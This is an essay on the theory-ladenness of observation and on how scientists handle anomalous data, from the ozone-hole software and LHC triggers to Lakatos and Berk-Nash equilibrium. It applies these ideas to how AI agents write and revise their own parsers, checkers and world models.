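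The most convincing position lies between these. In *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, a 2001 review of psychological experiments and historical cases, Brewer and Lambert concluded that beliefs influence perception, but strongly only when the evidence is ambiguous or degraded or the judgment is hard. In one experiment, first-year students watched an iron ball and a plastic ball fall. Those who expected the iron ball to fall faster were more likely to report that it had. For about 50 years after Galileo first looked at Saturn through a telescope, astronomers typically drew it with moons or handles, and never with rings. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, which observers detected by judging small changes in a spark. About 100 scientists published over 300 papers on N-rays before a visitor disturbed the apparatus and found that Blondlot's observers still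 reported detecting them. Brewer and Lambert doubt that the N-ray episode would have happened if Blondlot had had a meter with a clear reading.

### Data instead of observations

The dispute about perception matters less than it once seemed to, because most scientists use meters. In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) distinguished data from phenomena. Data are individual records, such as thermometer readings from samples of melting lead. The phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327.5 °C. No theory of lead predicts the individual readings, because they also depend on the thermometer, the purity of the sample and the care of the experimenter. The physiologist Bernard Katz's recordings of electrical activity in nerves, for example, included vibrations from a colleague's heavy tread on the stairs. Researchers infer the phenomenon from the data by discarding outliers, correcting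 for known disturbances and averaging, and they test theories against the result.

*Making contact with observations* objects that theories can predict data when combined with the right auxiliary hypotheses. It relies on Duhem's dictum that scientists cannot test a theory in isolation. But the data still go through a long chain of processing, and mistakes in that chain often have little to do with eyesight. Woodward (1989) lists uncontrolled background factors and errors in statistics or data reduction, and writes that the main worry about a claimed phenomenon is whether it is an artifact of the instrument or procedure. According to Brewer and Loschky (2005), in *Top down and bottom up influences on observation*, even Fodor had come to accept by 1991 that the data that constrain science are often not perceptual.

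Brewer and Lambert likewise suggest that theories may have their greatest effect in gathering, interpreting and evaluating data. In an experiment by Brewer and Chinn, one group read that dinosaurs were warm-blooded and another read that they were cold-blooded. The group whose reading agreed with a given piece of data found it more believable than the other group did. Physicists use the term "intellectual phase locking" for a pattern in published measurements of physical constants, in which the values cluster for some years, then one lands many standard deviations away and a new cluster forms around it. They attribute this to experimenters looking for errors in their equipment until they get roughly the accepted answer.

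Using a theory to process data does not necessarily guarantee a result that agrees with the theory. Robert Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units when he measured the charge of the electron with drops of oil. Woodward points out, in a later paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that Millikan's experiment could still have shown this assumption to be false. We can judge an assumption in the processing by whether a contrary result could still have appeared, and we can apply the same test to software.

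### A parser that drops a field

Suppose an agent plays a game that returns a grid of colored cells, a score and a number labeled `energy` after every action. Early on, the agent writes a parser, a function that turns this output into a short description for its later prompts. Energy hasn't changed so far, so the parser keeps only the grid and the score. Later the agent twice walks into a door from the same cell, with the same grid and score. The door opens the first time, when energy is 6, but stays shut the second time, when energy is 4. The two descriptions are identical, so a model that reads only the descriptions sees the same action in the same situation produce different results, and might reasonably conclude that the door opens at random.

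This is almost exactly Duhem's kind of theory-ladenness. The parser contains a small theory, that energy doesn't matter, and every description depends on it. The door's apparent randomness is an artifact of the kind that worried Woodward. Reasoning about the descriptions can't recover the missing number, although the contradiction between them is a hint that something is missing.

The agent can repair the damage if its scaffold saves the game's full output, because it can then write a better parser and run it over every past turn. The astronomer James Christy did something similar in 1978, when he noticed that a fuzzy patch on photographs of Pluto changed position over a month. Older photographs had been kept, and he had already examined many of them closely to calculate Pluto's orbit. He went back to them and used the patch to work out the orbit of a moon, Charon. If the scaffold saves only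 the descriptions, the agent can't recover the energy readings.

A check on the parser also has to use the full output. Physicists who detect gravitational waves face a similar problem, because they extract the signals with models based on the theory of relativity, which they want to test. One of their safeguards is to subtract the modeled signal from the data and see whether the remainder looks like plain noise. An agent can do the same by predicting the game's complete output and checking for errors, where a changing energy number would stand out. If the agent compared its predictions only with its own parser's descriptions, neither would include the energy number, so the test could not reveal that the parser had left it out.

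### A checker that rules out experiments

Constraint code is closer to Kuhn's pendulum example. The Aristotelian never times a swing because his theory gives him no reason to, and an agent with a faulty checker never learns what a blocked move would have done. But the stone swung whether or not the Aristotelian cared about it, so someone could time the swings later from a film of his experiment. A blocked move never happens, so no log records its result. An agent can therefore correct a bad parser by rereading the logs, but to correct a bad checker it has to let blocked moves through and see what they do.

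Directed experiments can still be useful. Brewer and Lambert describe a study by Klahr and Dunbar in which people had to work out what a function of a programmable device did. Those who designed their experiments around a theory did better on this task than those who worked more from the data. An agent limited to a hundred actions can't try everything, so it has to be selective too. Its code does harm when it rules out the action that would have shown the code to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the influence of theories on what scientists attend to is "neither inevitable nor irremediable", because scientists' interests change. A checker, by contrast, changes only when something in the loop leads the agent to revise it.

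### What the perceptual version would need

The claim about perception applies much less well to code. A parser can leave a number out of a description, but it cannot make the number look different in the stored output. An agent that opens the log finds `energy: 4` in plain text, as easy to read as a meter. On Brewer and Lambert's account, expectations seldom override evidence this clear. The agent can also read the parser and find the line that drops the field. People cannot inspect their own visual systems this way, and Fodor notes that psychologists needed experiments to learn how the Müller-Lyer illusion works.

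Fodor's distinction applies here because an agent has both of the parsers he described. When a language model reads a screen directly, everything in its prompt can affect the reading, including its notes about what it expects to find. A parser written in code is modular in Fodor's sense, because it applies the same rules to every screen, whatever the agent has come to believe. Using code instead of the model to read screens could therefore make the agent less prone to seeing what it expects. Churchland's reply applies too, since fixed rules may be wrong and would then produce the same error on every screen. But Churchland was objecting to assumptions that nobody can change, and an agent with write access can quickly change its parser.

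Something like the perceptual effect could still occur inside the model. A grid of several thousand numbers is hard to read even though each number is clear, and a model with a confidently written program in its prompt might skim the grid and report what the program predicts. That would resemble the students' trouble with the cards. But the cause would be how the model reads, and a confidently written note in plain English might have the same effect.

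### Comparing rival programs

Incommensurability also transfers poorly to code. Suppose an agent has two world models of the same game. In one, a door opens because the agent holds a key, and in the other, because ten turns have passed. Even if the programs share no variables, the agent can run both on the same recorded actions and count how many of the recorded screens each one reproduces. It can then compare the programs by this count without translating one into the other.

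Priestley and Lavoisier shared observations that they interpreted through different theories. Priestley taught Lavoisier a test in which the experimenter adds a gas to a sample in a tube over water and notes how far the water level changes. Priestley took the change as a measure of phlogiston. Lavoisier eventually took it as a measure of oxygen, but he still reported the same water levels as Priestley.

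Churchland's hard case is a single person who has mastered two theories, can see the world through either, and has no neutral standard for choosing between them. He thought this was the real difficulty, rather than communication between rival camps. An agent with two programs is in roughly this position, but the recorded screens give it a standard that is neutral between the programs. The screens are not neutral in every respect, since the game's designers decided what the output contains. They may also be insufficient for choosing, because two programs can reproduce the whole record and still predict different results for moves that nobody has made.

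The problem partly returns if the agent also writes the test. Suppose one version of the agent scores a program by how many cells of the next screen it predicts, and another by how many levels it helps to win. Each version may prefer its own program by its own standard. Kuhn thought that scientists in rival paradigms often argue past each other for this reason. A simple remedy for agents is to have someone else set the test. In systems that compare a world model with recorded screens, researchers mostly do this already by supplying the comparison.

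The claim about meaning still applies to code in a more ordinary form. Suppose an agent writes a function called `find_player()` that returns the position of the blue square, then writes notes such as "the player cannot cross water". If the blue square turns out to be a cursor, and the player is the red square that follows it, those notes actually describe the cursor. Correcting the function doesn't correct the notes. An agent that starts its next session with only the notes will take "player" to mean the red square and believe something false about it. The agent could again find the error by checking the full log, but it won't look unless it suspects that the meaning of "player" has changed.

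### Whether machine learning is theory-laden

Philosophers disagree about whether machine learning frees science from theory. Some hold that learning algorithms process data without any preconceived understanding of the subject. Wolfgang Pietsch takes the more moderate view that researchers bring in theory when they frame the problem and decide which variables are relevant, but that the algorithm has no built-in assumptions about how those variables depend on each other. Mel Andrews argues that machine learning is as theory-laden as the rest of science. As *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarizes the argument, theory is already present in the decision to investigate something and in the choice of what to measure.

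Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, find both sides too simple, because building a model and using it are different activities. They compare a trained network with the standard equations for an epidemic, which divide a population into susceptible, infected and removed people. The modelers include no path from infected back to susceptible because they assume, from immunology rather than from the data, that people who have had the disease become immune. In training a network, an optimization procedure adjusts the parameters until the prediction error is small, and the same procedure works for cancer risk and for income. Termine and colleagues call such a step theory-indifferent, meaning that it requires no reference to theories of the subject. But scientists need such theories to interpret the finished network's output. A theory may also enter a model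 in ways unrelated to how it was built, which they call theory-infection.

On this scheme, an agent's code and the model that writes it fall into different categories. The model's training procedure is largely theory-indifferent, but the text it runs on is full of human theories, so some infection seems likely. The code is more like the epidemic equations. When an agent writes a world model with a variable for the key but none for the turn number, it makes a choice like the epidemic modelers' decision to leave out reinfection. So even someone who regards machine learning as nearly theory-free should regard most self-written world models as theory-laden. Parsers are theory-laden too, because choosing which fields to keep is a judgment about what matters.

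The distinction between building and using matters most when an agent saves its code. While writing the parser, the agent can see its decision to drop `energy`, and perhaps the reason for it. In a later session, it may see only the function's name and a one-line description. It then uses the function as someone might read a thermometer, without thinking about how it works. This is usually fine, but if the function is named `get_full_state()`, the agent has no particular reason to suspect that anything is missing.

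## How scientists have treated results that did not fit

The closest historical parallel to constraint code is the software that NASA used in the 1980s to turn satellite measurements into maps of the ozone layer. The software checked for readings outside an expected range, but this did much less damage than a popular story suggests. According to that story, the satellite detected the ozone hole over Antarctica before anyone else did, but the software discarded the readings because they were too low. The Lawrence Hall of Science, in *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, still teaches that NASA scientists told their computer to ignore readings outside the expected range. If that were the whole story, the code would have hidden the evidence that its expected range was wrong.

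### Ozone readings below 180

From late 1978, a mapping instrument on the satellite, Nimbus-7, made about 50 million measurements a year of ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere. Software then worked out how much ozone would produce that light by comparing it with standard profiles, which are typical patterns of how ozone varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data at NASA, explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the software had 21 profiles, with totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (A total of 300 units corresponds to a layer of pure ozone 3 mm thick.) The software could not reliably process readings far outside this range, so it flagged them, and it flagged anything below 180 units as possibly wrong.

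This seemed safe at the time. In a 1990 letter to Pukelsheim, a statistician who was tracing the popular story, McPeters wrote that nobody had reported a reliable value that low before 1983 (the letter is published in Pukelsheim's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*). Models also predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer by only about 1% per decade, and nobody expected a large loss over one continent.

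The software therefore depended on theory in two places. The 180-unit threshold was based on a belief about which values were plausible, and a programmer could have changed it in a minute. The profiles were a deeper problem. None contained as little ozone as the hole did, so even without the threshold, the software could not have calculated the hole's ozone accurately.

Meanwhile, the British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone from the ground at its Halley station since 1956. Jonathan Shanklin, a young physicist, was checking a backlog of handwritten readings. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* quotes him as saying that he expected recent values to match those from a decade earlier, which would have reassured people about spray cans. Instead, he found spring ozone had been falling since the late 1970s. By 1984 the layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick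 as in earlier decades.

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) reported the decline that May in the *Nature* paper *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. The circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, so they looked for a chemical cause and suggested that extreme cold makes the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine. They also criticized the way scientists had often accepted, by default, the results of models built for 30° north as estimates for the whole planet.

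NASA's team was processing its data about nine months late, so it did not reach the readings from October 1983 until the middle of 1984. The number of flags for low ozone suddenly jumped. The team suspected the instrument, ruled that out, and then compared the readings with data from a ground station at the South Pole. The station's readings were a normal 300 units, while the satellite's were below 180. Nobody knew yet that the station's readings were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. South Pole data for October 1984 then matched the satellite's, and in December the team submitted an abstract to a conference in Prague the following August, but the British paper appeared before the conference.

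NASA had flagged the low readings but never deleted them. McPeters traced the myth that it had deleted them to a colleague who had not worked on the ozone data and gave a wrong answer on a television program. A reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017) quotes an interview in which Joe Farman, who led the British work, complained that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody was told. Farman did grant that NASA had kept the data. Bhartia and McPeters maintain that the team found the problem within hours. They are defending their own work, but the abstract supports their claim that they had found the low values before the British paper came out.

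Some of the delay had causes other than software. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low ozone values at Halley. His letter went to a center that did not run the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone there passed it on to the ozone team. Gavin Schmidt concludes that poor communication between separate groups was the main problem, more than overconfidence in algorithms.

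The check did limited harm because NASA kept the readings and someone noticed how many were failing. Once the team trusted the data, it extrapolated rough low-ozone profiles from the 200- and 250-unit ones and reprocessed the readings. Blocked moves produce no results to reprocess, but a move checker can easily count its rejections. If it rejects 2% of moves for a hundred turns and then starts rejecting 30%, the game or the agent's play has changed, and the agent can see this without knowing what any blocked move would have done.

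### Filters that discard data for good

Particle physicists permanently discard most of their data. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second inside each of the two largest detectors, too often to record everything. The detectors therefore use a trigger, a set of rules written in advance, to select which crossings to keep. Custom electronics use coarse information to select about 100,000 crossings a second, and computers then reduce these to a few thousand at most. A typical rule keeps any crossing that produces a muon (a heavy relative of the electron) above a certain momentum, because many interesting particles decay into muons.

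A trigger's efficiency is the share of wanted events that it keeps, which is what recall measures for a move checker. To estimate it, physicists need a sample of events collected without using that trigger. They record some crossings at random and also run looser triggers, keeping, for example, one in 1,000 of the events those triggers accept. They then count how many of the wanted events in this sample the main trigger would have kept. If the sample contains 50 wanted events and the main trigger fires on 45, its efficiency is about 90%, give or take 4 percentage points.

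This method works well for common events but poorly for rare ones. Roughly one proton collision in a billion produces a Higgs boson, so a random sample of a million crossings would probably contain none. For rare particles, physicists rely heavily on simulated collisions, which are based on their theories of how those particles behave. A particle that nobody has thought of is in neither the sample nor the simulation. For instance, many triggers look for tracks that start where the protons collide, so they can miss a particle that travels some distance before it decays. Physicists noticed this and wrote triggers for such particles. In 2024 CMS, one of the two detectors, also began using a neural network, trained on randomly recorded crossings, to keep crossings that look unusual.

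Letting a few rejected moves through has the same limit. It would soon reveal that a checker forbids castling, because players often want to castle, but it would probably miss a wrongly forbidden move that matters in one game in a million.

### Seven responses to an anomaly

NASA's team and the trigger designers were looking for errors in their own filters. Scientists can respond in several other ways when a result contradicts their theory. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) sorts these responses into seven types, based on whether people believe the data, whether they can explain the data or why they dismiss them, and whether they change the theory.

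| Response | Believe the data? | Explain? | Change the theory? | Historical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | no | no | no | Fossil experts discussed mass extinctions without mentioning iridium, a sign of a meteor impact |
| Reject | no | yes | no | Astronomers blamed Galileo's first observations on his telescope |
| Exclude | perhaps | no | no | Scientists in each field could treat the jiggling of tiny particles in water as another field's problem |
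| Hold in abeyance | yes | not yet | no | Astronomers left an oddity in Mercury's orbit for later |
| Reinterpret | yes | yes | no | Critics of the impact theory said the iridium had seeped down from limestone above |
| Make a peripheral change | yes | yes | slightly | An opponent of Galileo placed the Moon's mountains inside a smooth crystal sphere |
| Change the theory | yes | yes | yes | Believers in phlogiston went over to oxygen one by one |

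Six of the seven responses preserve the core of the old theory, but Chinn and Brewer chose their examples to illustrate the categories, so the list doesn't show how often scientists respond in each way. A later test (Chinn and Brewer's *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, 1998) largely supported the list and added an eighth response, being unsure whether the data are valid, as NASA's team was for several months.

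Some of these responses have counterparts in code. Chinn and Brewer describe an experiment in which children of six or seven believed that every block balances at its middle. When the experimenters gave them blocks with lead hidden in one end, the children declared those blocks impossible to balance and stopped worrying about them. An agent could do much the same by writing a world model that skips any level it fails to predict, so that the model fits all the remaining levels.

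### What working laboratories do

Finding out how often scientists respond in these ways requires watching them at work. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in leading American molecular biology laboratories, attending and recording their weekly meetings. He explains in *How scientists think* that the scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed, so recordings were more reliable than interviews.

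*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analyzed 12 of the meetings, four from each of three laboratories. The scientists discussed 417 results, and more than half (223) contradicted their predictions. In 196 of these cases, the scientists first blamed the method, for example a wrong incubation temperature. In the other 27 (12%), they offered a theoretical explanation.

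The scientists followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 appeared again. They explained 51 of these repeated results theoretically and blamed the method for the other 33, so the share of theoretical explanations rose from 12% to 61%. Dunbar told Times Higher Education that laboratories have developed fairly sophisticated structures for dealing with unexpected findings.

The scientists' initial suspicion looks reasonable, because 70 of the 154 unexpected results they followed up did not repeat. But they never followed up another 69, and the published counts don't show how many of those were real. When a result agreed with the prediction, they usually went straight on to the next experiment, so a faulty measurement that matched the theory was much less likely to be checked again than one that contradicted it. The laboratories were also among the best in their field, so ordinary ones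 may do worse.

Fugelsang and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with 32 participants. Each saw patients take a red or a blue pill and judged whether the red one caused happiness. Participants gave less weight to strong evidence that it did when a story about how the pill worked made this implausible. The effect was clear after 10, 20 and 30 patients but no longer statistically significant after 40. Participants still rated implausible theories lower at that point, so more data reduced the bias but did not remove it.

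Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan thought that Kuhn and similar writers had used history more to illustrate their claims than to test them. In *Scrutinizing Science* (1992, first published in 1988), they and other contributors tested specific claims by Kuhn, Lakatos and others against episodes from the physical sciences, including the chemical revolution and the false discovery of polywater. The editors first restated the claims in roughly neutral language so that contributors could compare them (Perry 2022, *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*).

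The cases confirmed Kuhn's view that large-scale theories, which the editors call guiding assumptions, exist and matter in the physical sciences. But the editors found no support for the idea that anomalies are insignificant. Scientists in these episodes apparently took unexpected results more seriously than Kuhn's account of normal science implies.

That conclusion is only moderately secure. Perry notes that all the cases come from the physical sciences and each had a single author. Cushing (1989), in *The justification and selection of scientific theories*, liked the idea of testing such models but doubted the value of testing many claims taken from a few philosophers. A claim may mean something different outside the theory it came from, so its failure doesn't necessarily count against the theory.

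### Where to put the blame

The habit of blaming the method first has a logical basis. Duhem's point that scientists cannot test a theory in isolation applies here, because a prediction follows from a hypothesis $H$ only with the help of auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ about instruments, background conditions and so on:

$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow O.$$

If the predicted observation $O$ does not occur, at least one of these statements must be false, but the scientist cannot tell which one by logic alone.

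By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and blamed the auxiliary assumption that astronomers knew of every planet large enough to affect the orbit. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle searched that part of the sky and found Neptune on the first night, about one degree from the predicted place.

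In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun was advancing by 38 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Later measurements put the excess at 43. He proposed that one or more unseen bodies closer to the Sun were the cause, and astronomers named the suspected planet Vulcan. A country doctor thought he had seen it cross the Sun, and two astronomers reported seeing it during an eclipse in 1878, but nobody could confirm any sighting. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for the 43 seconds without another planet.

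Le Verrier's reasoning was as good in 1859 as in 1846, and if anything he had better grounds for it, since the same method had already found one planet. Astronomers could not tell from the discrepancies alone that the fault lay with the auxiliary assumptions in 1846 and with Newton's theory in 1859. They also lost little by keeping that theory while Mercury remained a puzzle, because it worked nearly everywhere else and they had nothing better to replace it with.

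Kuhn defended normal science partly because he thought a scientist who stopped to examine every anomaly would seldom get anything important done. Every theory faces some discrepancies, and he wrote that "even the most stubborn ones usually respond at last to normal practice". The physicist Richard Muller, whom Chinn and Brewer quote, estimated that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95% of the time.

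The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when this protection is reasonable. He divided a research program into a hard core of central claims, which scientists agree not to blame, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust instead. In Newton's program, the laws of motion and gravity were the hard core, and the list of known planets belonged to the belt. Lakatos judged the protection by whether the program was progressive or degenerating. A program is progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions turn out to be correct, as happened with Neptune. It is degenerating if the adjustments only accommodate results that scientists already have.

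*Scrutinizing Science* casts some doubt on this as an account of history, because its editors also found no support for the claim that novel predictions are important. Lakatos's test may still be good advice. An adjustment made to fit known results will usually fit them whether or not it is true, so only further results can test it.

Blaming the instrument was the right response to a 2011 result from the OPERA experiment, which timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, over the roughly 730 km from CERN in Switzerland to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would, which relativity forbids. The statistical evidence was strong, and the team published the result after months of looking for a mistake. Other physicists pointed to a supernova whose neutrinos had reached Earth in 1987 within hours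 of its light. At the speed OPERA had measured, those neutrinos would have arrived about four years before the light, though they had much lower energies than OPERA's.

OPERA repeated the measurement with shorter pulses and got the same result. In early 2012 the team found a loose fiber-optic connection that had delayed a timing signal, and a smaller fault in a clock. With these corrected, the neutrinos were no faster than light, and a separate experiment in the same laboratory gave the same result. In the laboratories Dunbar studied, scientists usually considered a theoretical explanation once a result repeated, but repetition was a poor guide for OPERA because the second measurement used the same faulty connection.

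A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that nine anomalies in ten come from faults and one in ten from a false theory. Suppose also that a fault survives an independent check one time in five, while a real discrepancy always survives. After $k$ independent checks, the probability that the theory is false is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^{k}}.$$

This gives a probability of 10% with no checks, 36% after one and 74% after two. If every check shares the fault, as OPERA's repeat did, the probability stays at 10% however many checks there are.

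### A bug or a false theory

A coding agent faces Duhem's problem whenever its world model makes a wrong prediction. Suppose its program predicts that a door will stay shut on turn 41, but the door opens. The theory may be wrong, perhaps because doors in this game don't need keys. Or the theory may be right but the program has a bug, such as checking for the key before adding it to the inventory. The parser may have misread the screen, or the log may have paired the screen with the wrong action. Only the first is a false theory in the scientist's sense, but any of them can look like a line of code that needs fixing.

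Recently written code often has bugs, so an agent is sensible to suspect a bug first, just as Dunbar's scientists suspected their methods. But an agent that knows its parser sometimes fails can also blame the parser for any screen that contradicts its hypothesis. Chinn and Brewer describe a study in which people did something similar. Michael Gorman gave them a rule to discover and told them that 20% of the results might be wrong. When a result contradicted their hypothesis, they often assumed that it was one of the wrong ones.

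But an agent can test most of its auxiliary assumptions with far less time and effort than a scientist can. Astronomers spent decades looking for Vulcan, whereas an agent can print the inventory at turn 41, compare the parser's output with the raw screen and rerun the whole log, often in less than a minute. Kuhn's argument that investigating every anomaly takes too much time is therefore weaker for an agent, at least when the log contains what it needs. The argument is strong again if the agent has to play more turns to find out and has only a few left.

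Independent checks are harder to get because a second parser written by the same model may repeat the first one's mistake. The game's raw output can still reveal that mistake.

Peripheral changes are also easy to make in code. The agent could add a line that opens the door on turn 41, and the program would match the record perfectly. Such a line predicts nothing about any other turn, so by Lakatos's standard it is a degenerating change. A rule that doors open from turn 10 onwards would explain the same screen and also predict what happens on turn 42. The hypothesis that Neptune existed was this kind of addition, because astronomers could use it to work out where to look.

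Sometimes the best choice is to leave a mismatch for later. Astronomers could do this with Mercury because the discrepancy was in print and later generations knew about it. An agent that sets a mismatch aside may lose track of it when the session ends, unless its scaffold keeps a record. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) describes scaffolds that keep such records for agents exploring an unfamiliar world. One periodically rewrites a summary of the agent's best account, its open puzzles and the beliefs that evidence has contradicted. Another keeps rival accounts with their predictions and screens the agent's next test by which accounts it could refute. A third generates many candidate mechanisms and keeps those that best fit past events, without requiring any of them to predict something new. The researchers designed all three, so they are not self-built, but an agent that can edit its own scaffold could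 easily add a list of unexplained results.

Lakatos's account of scientific change may describe how agents revise their code better than Kuhn's does. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that most current systems that revise their own models make incremental updates to their scaffolds, which they consider closer to Lakatos's progressive changes than to a Kuhnian revolution. They offer these comparisons as a heuristic and do not count how many updates were of each kind. They also describe a more ambitious goal, a system that recognizes when its hard core has failed and reorganizes its basic concepts.

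The word "progressive" may be too generous. An incremental update can still be degenerating if it only repairs failures already in the log. Chu and colleagues say that a proposed revision should improve results on held-out tests or new experiments, which comes close to Lakatos's requirement. Whether a system meets it depends on what its loop checks before accepting a change.

Chu and colleagues treat the model's architecture and built-in biases as Lakatos's hard core, and its learned parameters as the protective belt. But an agent that writes its own scaffold usually can't change its parameters, so they belong to its core too, and the code it writes is the belt. In AutoHarness, for example, the system may rewrite both of the checker's functions many times, but it never revises the researchers' rule that only illegal moves and crashes count as failures.

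## When a false rule can survive all the evidence it allows

Astronomers kept measuring Mercury's orbit while they still accepted Newton's theory, so Einstein could later use the evidence against it. An agent whose own code blocks certain actions may never produce such evidence. Statisticians and economists have worked out fairly precisely when such a learner stays wrong forever, even if it reasons perfectly about everything it sees.

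### Probability zero

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after someone observes data $D$:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

Here $P(H)$ is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data, $P(D \mid H)$ is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and $P(D)$ is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses.

Suppose an agent thinks a door opens for whoever holds a key, but gives a one-in-a-million chance to the rival idea that it opens from turn 10 onwards. If each new observation is twice as probable under the rival, each one doubles the rival's odds. After 20 observations the two ideas are about equally likely, and after 30 the rival is ahead by roughly 1,000 to 1. If the agent had started the rival at exactly zero, doubling would have left it at zero after any number of observations.

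A program that can only express rules about the key gives the turn-10 rule a probability of zero in this sense. If the rules are strict and all of them fail, $P(D)$ is also zero and the formula has no answer, which at least alerts the agent. But many programs allow for noise, for example by assuming the door sticks one time in ten. Such a program can accommodate almost any record, so the agent ends up with whichever of its rules fits least badly.

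### A blocked option

A false rule can also last when the agent has given the truth a reasonable probability. For example, an agent might have five levers that give points at random. A, B, C and D give 1 point, with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. E gives 4 points with a probability of 20%, so it averages 0.8 points a pull, compared with 0.5 for D. The agent tries E twice, gets nothing, concludes that E is broken and writes a check that blocks it. This mistake is easy to make, because a working E gives nothing twice in a row 64% of the time.

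The agent then pulls each of the other levers 1,000 times. Its estimates of their payout rates will typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of the truth. It settles on D, which pays the half point a pull it predicted, but it forgoes another 0.3 points a pull for as long as it plays.

Suppose the agent still thought there was a 10% chance that E worked when it wrote the check. After a million pulls of A to D, it will still put the chance at 10%, because those four levers pay out at the same rates whether or not E works. AutoHarness, a real system, has the same problem because it gets no error signal when a checker rejects a legal move.

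### How long probing takes

The agent could let itself pull E on a random fraction $e$ of its turns. If each such pull reveals the mistake with probability $q$, then every turn has a chance $eq$ of exposing the rule. The expected wait $W$ satisfies

$$W = 1 + (1 - eq)\,W, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \frac{1}{eq},$$

because one turn passes and then, with probability $1 - eq$, the agent is back where it started. For lever E, $q$ is 0.2, since a single payout proves that it works. Over 10,000 turns, the results are roughly as follows.

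| Share of turns spent probing | Expected wait if E works | Points lost if E works | Points lost if E is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | forever | 3,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 500 turns | 150 | 50 |
| 10% | 50 turns | 15 | 500 |

An agent that gives E a 10% chance of working should expect to lose about 300 points if it never probes, 60 if it probes on 1% of turns, and 450 if it probes on 10%. Probing on 1% of turns is better than never probing if the chance that E works is above about 2%.

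A short burst of 20 pulls in a row would be better still, lowering the expected loss to about 12 points. The burst loses 10 points if E is broken, and a working E would yield nothing on all 20 pulls only about 1% of the time. But if somebody repaired a broken E on turn 5,000, only an agent that was still trying it would find out.

These figures depend on mistakes doing little harm. Pulling a broken lever loses half a point, but an agent that tries a forbidden database command could delete a customer's records. That agent should test the rule on a copy of the database or follow it without testing.

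Probing also fails if the agent can't recognize the result. Suppose its parser records whether a lever paid, but not how much. E would then appear to work but pay only 20% of the time, tied with A for the lowest rate. The agent would correct its belief that E is broken but never learn that E is the best lever.

### The best fit within a wrong model

An agent can stay wrong even about actions that it takes all the time. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, analyze an agent that has a set of hypotheses, none of which is true. Each hypothesis $\theta$ gives a probability $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every outcome $y$ of every action $x$. If the true probabilities are $Q(y \mid x)$ and the agent takes action $x$ a fraction $\sigma(x)$ of the time, the distance between the hypothesis and the truth is

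$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\; E\!\left[\ln \frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where the average $E$ uses the true probabilities. The distance is zero if the hypothesis gives the right probabilities for every action the agent takes. With enough data, Bayes' rule leads the agent to whichever hypotheses have the smallest distance, even if that distance is large.

A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a combination of behavior and belief in which the agent's actions are the best ones given its belief, and its belief is the closest fit to the data those actions produce. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behavior settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium. An action that the agent never takes has $\sigma(x) = 0$ and drops out of the sum, so a hypothesis can be badly wrong about that action without fitting the data any worse. The agent that blocks lever E is therefore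 in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is convinced that E is broken.

One of their examples is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticizes the student, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the feedback has no effect. But the instructor believes that

$$\text{second score} = \text{first score} + \text{effect of the feedback} + \text{noise}.$$

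She wants high second scores but dislikes giving undeserved feedback. Criticizing an above-average score $s$ lowers her utility by $\kappa s$, where $\kappa$ measures how much she minds.

With $\kappa = 1.81$, Esponda and Pouzo's formulas give an equilibrium in which she criticizes every score below 1, which is 84% of them. The first scores she criticizes average −0.29, and those students' second scores average 0, so she concludes that criticism adds 0.29 points. The scores she praises average 1.53 and are also followed by an average of 0, so praise seems to take away 1.53. Criticism therefore looks about 1.81 points better than praise. Criticizing a score of $s$ lowers her payoff by $1.81s$, so it seems worthwhile whenever $s$ is below 1, which is the rule she already follows.

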